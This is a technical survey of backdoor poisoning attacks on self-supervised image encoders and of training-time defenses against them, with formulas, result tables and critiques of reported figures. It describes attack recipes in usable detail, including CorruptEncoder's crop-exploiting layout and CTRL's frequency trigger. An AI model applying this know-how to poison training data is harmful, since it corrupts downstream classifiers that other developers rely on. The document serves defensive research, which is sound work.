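# Training-time defenses against poisoning in self-supervised image pretraining

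## How can a few poisoned images plant a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder?

Self-supervised pretraining trains an image-recognition network on unlabeled images. The network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and images with similar content should have similar embeddings. Other developers can then use a modest number of labeled examples to build classifiers on those embeddings, for instance for traffic signs or satellite photographs. Because pretraining needs no labels, the images can come straight from the web. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained one encoder on about 940 million public Instagram images, far too many for anyone to look through.

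That openness lets an attacker plant a backdoor in the encoder by posting altered images where a data-collection script will find them. The encoder then behaves normally on ordinary images. But when an image contains a pattern the attacker chose (the trigger), classifiers built on the encoder tend to assign it to a class the attacker also chose (the target class). Training-time defenses aim to stop the encoder from learning this association.

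### Training on pairs of views

The software makes two randomly altered copies of each image. It typically cuts out a random region and enlarges it to full size, sometimes mirrors it, shifts the colors and adds some blur. Each random change is called an augmentation, each altered copy is a view, and two views of the same image form a positive pair. Training adjusts the encoder until the two views in a positive pair have nearly the same embedding. The encoder therefore has to pick up what the two views have in common, which in ordinary photographs is largely the object or the scene.

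Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and tested its augmentations one at a time. With a single augmentation, the network could match positive pairs almost perfectly but still learned poor embeddings. They suspected that with cropping alone, the network relied on color, because two crops of one photograph usually share a color distribution and a color histogram is enough to tell photographs apart. Adding color shifts removes this shortcut. A backdoor trigger is the same kind of shortcut, but an attacker adds it deliberately.

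SimCLR works on a batch of N images at a time, which gives 2N views. The encoder computes an embedding for each view, and a small additional network, the projection head, maps that embedding to a vector z. (Developers throw the projection head away after training and keep the encoder.) For a positive pair of views i and j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

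The function sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The index k runs over all views in the batch except i, so the sum contains i's positive partner j and 2(N − 1) views of other images, called negatives. The temperature τ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Researchers call losses of this form InfoNCE, and they call training that pulls positive pairs together while pushing negatives apart contrastive learning.

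In a batch of two images, view i has one partner and two negatives. If τ is 0.5, the partner's similarity is 0.9, and the negatives' similarities are 0.1 and −0.2, then the exponentials are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(−0.4) = 0.67. The fraction is 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. If the partner's similarity were only 0.3, the fraction would drop to 0.49 and the loss would rise to 0.71. Training can lower the loss by raising the similarity of the pair or lowering that of the negatives, and the formula does not depend on what the images show.

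SimCLR needs large batches to get enough negatives. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives per pair. MoCo (He et al.) avoids this by storing negatives in a queue. A query encoder embeds one view of each image, and a momentum encoder embeds the other. The queue holds the momentum encoder's output from many recent batches, and these vectors serve as the negatives in a loss of the same form as SimCLR's. Gradient descent updates only the query encoder. After each step, the momentum encoder's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the query encoder's (one thousandth by default), which keeps vectors from different batches comparable. Most of the attack experiments use a later version, MoCo v2.

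BYOL uses no negatives. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train an online network to predict, from one view of an image, the vector that a target network computes from the other view. The online network makes this prediction with an additional part, the predictor, and the target network's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's. The loss is 2 − 2cos(p, z′), where p is the prediction and z′ is the target's vector, so it reaches zero when the two point the same way. The loss would also be zero if the network gave every image the same vector. Grill and colleagues never saw this happen, and they hypothesize that the predictor and the slow-moving average together make such solutions unstable. The lack of negatives changes little for the attacker, because BYOL still pulls the two views of each image together.

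### What the attacker can and cannot do

*DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on recognizing images that carry a trigger, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One controls the whole pretraining run and releases a backdoored encoder for others to download. The other only adds poisoned images to the unlabeled data. Training-time defenses address the second kind, because someone who downloads a finished encoder can't change how it was trained.

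*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes a threat model that later work mostly keeps. The attacker posts images on the web and hopes that a scraper collects some of them. The attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the training settings, and never touches the downstream classifier, whose labeled training images stay clean. Pretraining uses no labels that the attacker could falsify, but the attacker does need some pictures of the target class, from three to several hundred depending on the attack.

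The defender here is whoever runs the pretraining. They choose the augmentations, the loss and the length of training, and can drop any image. They do not know the trigger, the target class, or whether an attack has occurred. Some defenses also assume a base set, a small collection of images that the defender trusts to be clean.

### Why poisoning works without labels

In ordinary supervised training, an attacker can paste a trigger on pictures of anything and label them all "dog". Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the attacker instead adds the trigger only to pictures that already show dogs. Saha and colleagues explain that the trigger looks almost the same every time, so detecting it is an easy way for the encoder to match the two views of a poisoned image. They add that because the trigger appears only with the target class, the encoder comes to treat it as a feature of that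 class. At test time, the trigger alone can then be enough for a picture to be classified as a dog, whatever else it shows.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, put the idea into a small formula. Let x be a clean target-class image, r the trigger, and f the encoder, and suppose that the embedding of the poisoned image is a weighted mix, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α between 0 and 1 measures how much the trigger dominates. Write x⁺ and r⁺ for the same things in the other view. The similarity that training tries to raise is then

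$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top} f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top} f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top} f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term is normal learning about the target class, and the second teaches the encoder to recognize the trigger. The bracketed part, which creates the backdoor, grows as the trigger's embedding moves toward that of the target class, so the ordinary training objective pushes the two together. Real encoders mix features linearly only approximately, so the derivation is more a guide to the mechanism than a proof about any particular network.

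It predicts that a stronger trigger is not always better. Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected similarity between a clean target-class image and a triggered image from another class. The bound is α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small non-negative number. With ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.04 for α = 0.1, 0.55 for α = 0.8, and slightly below zero for α = 0.95. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, show the same rise and fall. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbors of triggered images climbed from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success also rose and fell, at slightly higher trigger strengths. In supervised training, success rises to about 100% as the trigger gets stronger and stays there.

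Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that a poisoned image's normal content ties it to the clean images of the target class, while its trigger ties it to the other poisoned images. Poisoned images therefore end up in the same region of the embedding space as those clean images, which matters for any defense that tries to tell them apart. A trigger strong enough to obscure the content breaks the tie to the clean images.

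Researchers disagree somewhat about which pairs of views plant the backdoor. Saha and colleagues ran a control in which one view came from the poisoned image and the other from its clean original, so the trigger never appeared in both. The downstream classifier then misclassified an average of 52 triggered test images as the target class, against 461 in the normal attack and 23 with a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues conclude that the trigger has to be in both views. But the attack in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) works very well with what looks like the opposite case, where one view shows only the target-class object and the other only the trigger.

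The two results are probably compatible. In the control experiment, both views still contained the target-class object, so the encoder could match them by the object alone. When one view contains the object and the other contains the trigger, the views have much less in common, and the encoder can hardly match them without giving the object and trigger similar embeddings. If this explanation is right, there are two ways to plant the same backdoor, and a change in cropping that blocks one may not block the other.

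### Four attacks that the defenses have to meet

The patch attack of Saha and colleagues is the simplest. They pasted a colored square (the trigger), 50 pixels on a side, at random positions on about 650 pictures of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. They then counted false positives, meaning test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class when the trigger was pasted on them. Across ten pairs of trigger and target class, the average count was 461 with MoCo v2 and 1,442 with BYOL, or about 9% and 29% of the 4,950 test images outside the target class. (Zhang and colleagues remark that the counts convert to less than 10%, which fits MoCo v2 but not BYOL.) The counts varied widely between pairs. With BYOL, the count was 289 when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 when it was "gas mask".

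Random cropping often cuts off the patch. CTRL, the attack of Li and colleagues, avoids this with a frequency trigger that covers the whole image. The attacker converts the image to a format that separates brightness from color, transforms the color channels into spatial frequencies, raises the strength of two chosen frequencies, and transforms everything back. This adds a faint repeating pattern that people do not notice and that survives in any crop. The attacker can also use a weak trigger in the training data, to stay hidden, and a stronger one at test time. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, increasing only the test-time strength raised the success rate from 36% to 99%.

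With 1% of the images poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, CTRL succeeded on 85% of triggered images in CIFAR-10, 69% in CIFAR-100 and 20% in ImageNet-100. The patch attack succeeded on 33%, 4% and 10%, and did no better than chance when the patch was always in the same corner. These experiments used crops, flips, color changes and conversion to gray, but not the Gaussian blur in the original SimCLR recipe, so the claim that the trigger survives standard augmentation applies only to the four augmentations used.

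CorruptEncoder, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, exploits random cropping. It cuts an object of the target class out of a photograph and places it on an unrelated background, with a patch trigger some distance away. The researchers worked out the layout that maximizes the chance that one of two random crops contains only the object, or part of it, while the other contains the trigger and none of the object. For a side-by-side layout, the background should be about twice as wide as the object and the same height, with the object at one edge and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. Three pictures of the target class are enough to make all 650 poisoned images.

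*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks one image for a future classifier to get wrong, joins it with a picture of the target class, either side by side or one above the other, and adds many such composites to the training data. Two random crops of a composite often contain different halves, and training pulls the representations of those halves together. The success rate is the share of chosen images that the classifier assigns to the target class, usually over ten runs with one image each. The reported 0.8 for CIFAR-10 pretraining with STL10 as the downstream dataset therefore means about eight runs out of ten, and is not comparable with a rate over thousands of triggered images.

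Zhang and colleagues tested all four attacks on encoders they pretrained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, at a poison rate of 0.5%. The table shows the share of triggered images that were classified as the target class in four downstream tasks. ImageNet100-A contains the classes used in pretraining, and ImageNet100-B contains 100 other classes.

| Attack | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet100-B | Pets | Flowers |
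|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18% |
| PoisonedEncoder, with a patch trigger added | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89% |

PoisonedEncoder's measured success depends heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues found the attack no better than chance, because it targets particular images and they measured it on all triggered ones. Zhang and colleagues later gave it a patch trigger and got 77%.

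More recently, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, ran six poisoning attacks, including these four, in a common framework and also found generally low success rates. The patch attack depended heavily on image resolution, and CTRL on both the dataset and the training method. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder required the attacker to know the downstream task. If a defense brings the patch attack's success rate down to 1% on ImageNet-100, the attack may already have been weak, so the undefended success rate is needed to judge the defense. Newer attacks, such as that of Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, are designed to be stronger under the same restrictions.

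### How to read the numbers

The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class. Chance alone gives about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so a 10% success rate means the attack failed on CIFAR-10 but had a real effect on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attacks barely change it, so a developer would not notice them in normal testing. Defenses often lower it.

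Defenses that look for poisoned images are also measured by their true-positive rate, the share of poisoned images they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of clean images they flag by mistake. Because poisoned images are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more clean images than poisoned ones. For example, if 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. The other 50 poisoned images stay in the training data.

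The poison rate is the share of all pretraining images that the attacker has altered. The patch attack and CTRL alter only images of the target class, so the share altered within that class is much higher. When all classes are equally large, this share equals the poison rate multiplied by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | Images altered at a 1% poison rate | Share of the target class |
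|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| ImageNet-100, version of Li and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| ImageNet-100, version of Saha and colleagues | about 130,000 | about 1,300 | about 1,300 | 100% |

A poison rate of 1% thus means different things on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, the encoder still trains on 4,500 clean images of the target class. On the other datasets, if the attacker alters existing images rather than adding new ones, no clean images of that class remain, and a perfect filter would delete the whole class from the pretraining data. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues with 650 poisoned images, the poison rate was 0.5%, which was half of the target class. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they could not exceed 0.1%, because that rate already required altering every picture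 of a Rottweiler. That attack produced 1,013 false positives, about 2% of the test images.

The attacks weaken quickly at lower poison rates. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the patch attack produced an average of 1,683 false positives at a poison rate of 1%, but almost no more than the normal number at 0.05% (around 65 images). CTRL had a 12% success rate on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.1% (50 images). The conversion does not apply to CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder because they add new composite images and leave the target class's clean images unchanged.

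### Three places to intervene

This kind of backdoor needs poisoned images in the training data, views that either contain both the trigger and the target class or pair a view of one with a view of the other, and a training objective that pulls those views together. A defender who runs the training can interfere with each of these.

A defender can change the views by choosing augmentations that cut out the trigger, blur it, or keep it from being paired with the target-class object. The defender does not have to know which images are poisoned, but the change also affects clean images, and the encoder relies on augmentation to learn useful embeddings.

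Defenses that remove or isolate images score each image, for instance by its loss or its similarity to other images, and then exclude the suspicious ones or treat them differently. The rest of the training can stay the same. These defenses depend on the score separating poisoned images from clean ones, which can be hard because poisoned images lie close to clean images of the target class in the embedding space.

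The remaining option is to change the training objective or its schedule, which sets how long the encoder minimizes a given loss and which images it trains on at each stage. Saha and colleagues found that encoders trained with two older objectives that do not align views hardly learned the backdoor, though their clean accuracy was far lower. Repairs to a finished encoder, such as fine-tuning it on clean images, come after all three options, when the backdoor is already in place.

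## Why do defenses built for labeled training fail here?

In ordinary labeled training, two patterns help detectors separate poisoned images from clean ones. The network learns poisoned images sooner, so their loss falls first, and poisoned images tend to form their own cluster within the target class. Both patterns are much weaker in self-supervised contrastive training, and most detectors that rely on them miss the large majority of poisoned images there.

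### Poisoned images are easy to learn

In labeled training, the loss on an image is high when the network gives the image's label a low probability. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren et al., 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the average loss of poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). Every poisoned image contains the same clue to the same label, whereas the network has to learn what a dog looks like from thousands of varied pictures.

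Deleting low-loss images early in training still does not work well. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and 50 or 100 of them are enough for the most powerful attacks. If the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap on purpose. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces each image's loss ℓ with

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

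While an image's loss ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once ℓ drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up by gradient ascent. This keeps the loss of clean images from settling near zero, but the loss of poisoned images falls so fast that it still gets there. After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then minimizes the loss on all other images and maximizes it on the isolated ones, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

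Isolating a small set of images is enough because the poisoned images share a target class. When half of CIFAR-10 carried a patch trigger, isolating 1% of the images cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% without a defense to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

When Li, Koren and colleagues turned off the gradient ascent by setting γ to zero, so that the model trained on the ordinary loss, the isolated 1% contained many clean images. Loss alone was therefore a weak detector of poisoned images, even with labels.

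### Poisoned images form their own cluster

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on the suspect data and records its last hidden layer's activations for every training image. It groups the activations by label, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and splits each group into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the defender has to decide whether either is suspicious. Clean classes tend to split into clusters of similar size, while a poisoned class yields one small cluster. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data.

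*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for outliers among images with the same label. For each label, the method finds the direction v along which the network's internal representations vary most. If R(x) is the representation of image x and R̄ is the average representation for that label, the image's outlier score is ((R(x) − R̄) · v)². The method deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

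Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and the poisoned group in any direction. They also prove that this works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. If 10% of the class is poisoned, that threshold is 60σ², which puts the averages almost 8σ apart. Detection can also succeed with less separation.

Both methods need labels to train the network that separates the groups and to compare a poisoned image with its own class rather than with the whole dataset. They also assume that less than half of a class is poisoned, an assumption that fails on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 1%.

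The kind of attack also matters. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters as effective against many attacks that use patches or false labels. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels the image as a speed limit sign, the image differs from the rest of its assigned class in content as well as in the trigger. But poisoned images in self-supervised attacks usually do show the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a similar problem in labeled training, where the poisoned images lie close to clean target-class images in the network's representation. In tests on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, Spectral Signatures was given the class to search and allowed to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

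### The same triggers in contrastive training

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, by Li and colleagues, the group behind CTRL, directly compares supervised and contrastive training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The contrastive methods are SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, which they count as contrastive although it has no negatives. For the frequency trigger and a 5-by-5-pixel patch, they poisoned only target-class images in both settings, at a rate of 1%, so false labels cannot explain the differences. The frequency trigger worked well enough for a meaningful test, with success rates on CIFAR-10 of 98% for SimCLR, 62% for BYOL and 89% for MoCo.

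The loss on poisoned images again fell faster than the loss on clean images in supervised training, but in contrastive training the two fell at about the same pace with all three methods and on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the contrastive loss on poisoned images was slightly lower, but it did not drop early. The patch trigger and three other network architectures gave similar results. The supervised networks trained for 20 epochs and the encoders for 500, but each comparison between poisoned and clean images is within a single training run.

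Li and colleagues' explanation for this is that a supervised network can predict a poisoned image's label from the trigger alone. In contrastive training, they argue, the attack works only if the encoder also learns the image's normal content, which takes as long as it does for clean images. To test this, they estimated how much information a poisoned image's embedding retains about the clean original. As they strengthened the trigger, the supervised network soon lost most of this information, but the attack kept working. In contrastive training, the information declined gradually, and the attack failed once too little remained.

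The form of the loss may also hide some of the difference. A supervised network can bring the loss on an easy image close to zero, but InfoNCE also depends on the negatives. With a batch of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5, as in these experiments, each view has 1,022 negatives. If all similarities are equal at the start, the loss is ln(1,023), or 6.9. If the positive pair matches perfectly and the negatives have a similarity of zero, the loss is still ln(1 + 1,022/e²), or 4.9. The loss on an easily matched image therefore can't fall far below the loss on other images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BYOL has no negatives and its poisoned images did not stand out either.

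A further experiment suggests that the training objective matters more than the images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored SimCLR encoder, together with a classifier, on a small labeled dataset of 50 clean images from each class and 50 poisoned images from the target class. The loss again fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

### Overlap with the target class

Contrastive training also changes how poisoned images cluster. Li and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that plots embeddings on a flat map and tries to keep neighbors close together. After supervised training, poisoned images and clean target-class images formed clearly separate groups despite sharing a label, but after contrastive training the groups overlapped heavily.

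Because t-SNE maps can distort distances, they also measured the overlap with an entanglement ratio. They took n = 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. For each of m = 1,000 other clean target-class images, they found the k nearest neighbors in this collection. The entanglement ratio for class c is the average share of those neighbors that belong to c:

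$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{x \in D^t}\;\sum_{x' \in N_k(f(x))} \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ belongs to } c]$$

f is the encoder, Dᵗ is the set of m target-class images, and N_k(f(x)) is the set of k images whose embeddings are nearest to f(x). The indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio for the poisoned images was about 31%, roughly as high as for the target class. If all 101 groups were evenly mixed, it would be about 1%. (CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the 31% presumably comes from smaller samples than the stated 800 and 1,000.) The poisoned images also had a much higher ratio than the non-target classes in the other contrastive experiments. In supervised training, their ratio was about the same as that of any non-target class.

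Using an earlier layer of the encoder does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues cut off a SimCLR encoder at four depths and trained a classifier on each version. The attack largely failed only on the shallowest version, where its success rate was 15.2%, but clean accuracy there was just 64.5%. As depth increased, clean accuracy rose to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, and the attack success rate rose to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%.

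Poisoned images can sometimes be detected despite the overlap. Li and colleagues gave Activation Clustering the true labels, and it still failed to identify the target class, which had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. They also tried SCAn, which looks for classes whose embeddings fit a mixture of two groups. At a 1% false-positive rate, its true-positive rate for the frequency trigger was 66.5% in supervised training but 28% in contrastive training. For the patch trigger, it fell only from 71.8% to 63.3%. They found that images with the trigger lie unusually close to one another, which some later defenses use.

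### How the borrowed detectors perform

ABL's fixed threshold of 0.5 makes little sense for a contrastive loss, which has a different range. Li and colleagues therefore set the threshold relative to how far the loss falls during training, but kept ABL's gradient ascent. The table shows ABL's true-positive rates on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%.

| Share of all images isolated | Frequency trigger, supervised | Frequency trigger, contrastive | Patch trigger, supervised | Patch trigger, contrastive |
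|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

Against the frequency trigger, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) was set to isolate 1% of the training images. It isolated 464 of the 500 poisoned images in supervised training, but only 12 in contrastive training. Unlearning the images it isolated in contrastive training would therefore mostly mean unlearning clean ones.

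Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, adapted five supervised detectors to SimCLR on CIFAR-10. They tested ABL, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, Spectre (which refines the spectral approach with robust statistics) and Beatrix (which examines products between pairs of activations, or Gram matrices). They left out Strip and CT because both depend on labels.

The attacks were a checkerboard patch, a colored square and CTRL. The poison rate was 1% for CTRL and apparently 5% for the patches. (The detection table gives 0.5%, but its percentages fit 2,500 poisoned images, and another table gives 5%.) The last column shows each detector's average in labeled training against seven attacks, most of them different from these three.

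| Detector | Adaptation | Checkerboard | Colored square | CTRL | Average | Average with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Self-supervised encoder supplies the embeddings | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 51.9% |
| Spectre | Self-supervised encoder supplies the embeddings | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 68.2% |
| Beatrix | All images together, not class by class | 0.9% | 2.8% | 73.4% | 25.7% | 70.4% |
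| Activation Clustering | All images together, not class by class | 6.7% | 9.9% | 36.8% | 17.8% | 48.9% |
| ABL | Contrastive loss replaces the supervised loss | 5.8% | 6.2% | 20.2% | 10.7% | 60.4% |

(For Spectre, the paper prints an average of 0.64%, but its three rates average 1.1%.)

The detectors do better on some attacks than their averages suggest. Both patch attacks had success rates below 10%, and as Pan and colleagues point out, a weak backdoor leaves little difference to detect. CTRL is a more informative test because its success rate was 81.4%. Beatrix found 73.4% of the poisoned images at a false-positive rate of 2.8%, and removing the flagged images cut the attack's success rate to 16.8%. Training without labels therefore still leaves some separation between poisoned and clean images in the embeddings, at least for this trigger.

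Spectral Signatures did worse than random selection on the patches. It flagged 7.9% of the clean images but only 2 of the 2,500 poisoned images with the checkerboard. Across a whole unlabeled dataset, the direction of greatest variation probably reflects differences between kinds of objects, and the poisoned images, which all show one class, may not be extreme in that direction.

### Does this rule out loss-based detection?

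The contrastive loss carries some information about which images are poisoned, although Li and colleagues conclude that ABL is ineffective against contrastive attacks. With the frequency trigger, ABL caught 39.6% of the poisoned images when it isolated 5% of the dataset. Li and colleagues attribute ABL's higher true-positive rates at larger isolation rates mainly to the low poison rate, but that explanation seems incomplete, because isolating 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones whatever the poison rate. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, ABL caught 20.2% of the CTRL images while flagging only 1.3% of the clean ones.

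The information about which images are poisoned is too diffuse for ABL to use. Even after isolating 20% of the dataset, ABL missed more than a third of the images with the frequency trigger. When it isolated 5%, about 300 poisoned images remained in the training data, and more than 90% of the isolated images were clean.

Li and colleagues kept ABL's gradient ascent, so their tests covered more than passive observation. But ABL applies the same rule to every image, so it can only amplify an existing tendency for the model to learn poisoned images faster. The results are evidence against ranking images by the ordinary contrastive loss, with or without gradient ascent. They do not rule out training a separate detector to give poisoned and clean images different losses, as ASSET does with the help of a base set.

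Where labels exist, loss-based detection is still improving. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) introduces HARVEY, which trains a heavily backdoored network to find the poison. HARVEY starts with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, where poisoned images are overrepresented. It trains a network on those images, makes it unlearn the rest, and uses the network's loss to choose a more heavily poisoned subset for the next round. After several rounds, it discards the images it identifies as poisoned and trains a new network on the remainder. HARVEY kept the success rate of six attacks below 2% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. With ABL, the success rate reached almost 100% in one of the same tests.

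HARVEY's loss is C(1 − p(y|x)), where C is a constant and p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to image x's label y, so the method cannot run on unlabeled images. A self-supervised version would need another score to find a first subset rich in poison. The contrastive loss might provide one for some triggers, because the fifth of CIFAR-10 that ABL isolated contained about three times as many images with the frequency trigger as a random fifth would. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhao and Wressnegger tested whether that is enough to start the process.

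## Can cropping, cutting and mixing images keep patch triggers from being learned?

Poisoned images are hard to identify in contrastive training, so a defense that doesn't need to find them is attractive. The simplest option is to change the augmentations, which apply to every image. Researchers have tested two such changes against patch triggers: i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of images into other images, and localized cropping, which takes both views of an image from nearly the same place. Each sharply weakened the attack used to test it, but the two attacks were different.

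The idea of using these augmentations against patch triggers comes from labeled training. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested CutMix, which pastes a random rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Borgnia and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on training images of one CIFAR-10 class, the target class, and measured how often adding the patch to images of another class made the network assign them to the target class. When every training image in the target class carried the patch, CutMix cut the success rate from 100% to 36%. When a tenth of them did, the rate fell from 57% to 23%. Mixup, which blends two whole images, left the rate at 100% in the first case and lowered it to 42% in the second. Borgnia and colleagues suggest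 that CutMix does better because it can cut the patch apart.

### How i-CutMix works without labels

CutMix mixes labels as well as images, but self-supervised pretraining has no labels. *i-Mix* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to improve embeddings rather than security, solves this by treating each image in a batch as its own class. In a batch of N images, the virtual label of image i is a list of N numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

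The software makes two views of every image as usual. It then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and replaces a rectangle in the first view of image i with the same region from the first view of another image, j. The rectangle covers a share 1 − λ of the view. The virtual label of the mixed view has λ in position i and 1 − λ in position j. The second views stay unmixed, and the encoder has to work out which of them the mixed view belongs to. If z is the vector for the mixed view and z̃ₙ the vector for the second view of image n, the loss is

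$$\ell = -\lambda \log p_i - (1-\lambda)\log p_j, \qquad p_n = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,\tilde z_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,\tilde z_k)/\tau)}$$

For MoCo, the sum in the denominator also includes the vectors in the queue as additional negatives. For BYOL, the online network predicts the average of the two target vectors, weighted by λ and 1 − λ.

Suppose image i is a poisoned picture of a Rottweiler, image j is a clean picture of a harbor, and views are 224 pixels square. A 112-by-112 square of harbor covers a quarter of the dog view, so λ is 0.75. If the encoder responds to the whole mixed view and gives the dog a probability of 0.70 and the harbor 0.25, the loss is 0.61. An encoder that responds only to the trigger might give the dog 0.98 and the harbor 0.01, for a loss of 1.17. The same probabilities would give a loss of 0.02 in ordinary contrastive training, where the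 dog would be the only right answer.

The penalty is larger when the trigger moves to the other image. If the rectangle comes from the Rottweiler picture and brings the trigger into the harbor view, the correct target is three-quarters harbor. An encoder that responds only to the trigger still assigns 0.98 to the Rottweiler picture, so the loss is 3.46.

### What i-CutMix does to the patch attack

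Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested i-CutMix on ImageNet-100 against the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. The patch covered about 5% of the image, and results are again averaged over ten target classes. Tejankar and colleagues compared i-CutMix with their own filter, PatchSearch, which deletes images containing a small region that behaves like a trigger. They used MoCo-v2 and BYOL to train a small convolutional network, and MoCo-v3 to train a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small tiles.

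The table shows the number of false positives among the 4,950 triggered test images, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Training method | Poison rate | No attack | Attack, no defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 0.5% | 35 (0.7%) | 703 (14.2%) | 124 (2.5%) | 37 (0.8%) | 29 (0.6%) |
| BYOL | 0.5% | 25 (0.5%) | 2,080 (42.0%) | 365 (7.4%) | 33 (0.7%) | 23 (0.5%) |
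| MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 27 (0.5%) | 1,709 (34.5%) | 242 (4.9%) | 40 (0.8%) | 19 (0.4%) |
| MoCo-v3 | 1% | 27 (0.5%) | 2,536 (51.2%) | 434 (8.8%) | 76 (1.5%) | 41 (0.8%) |

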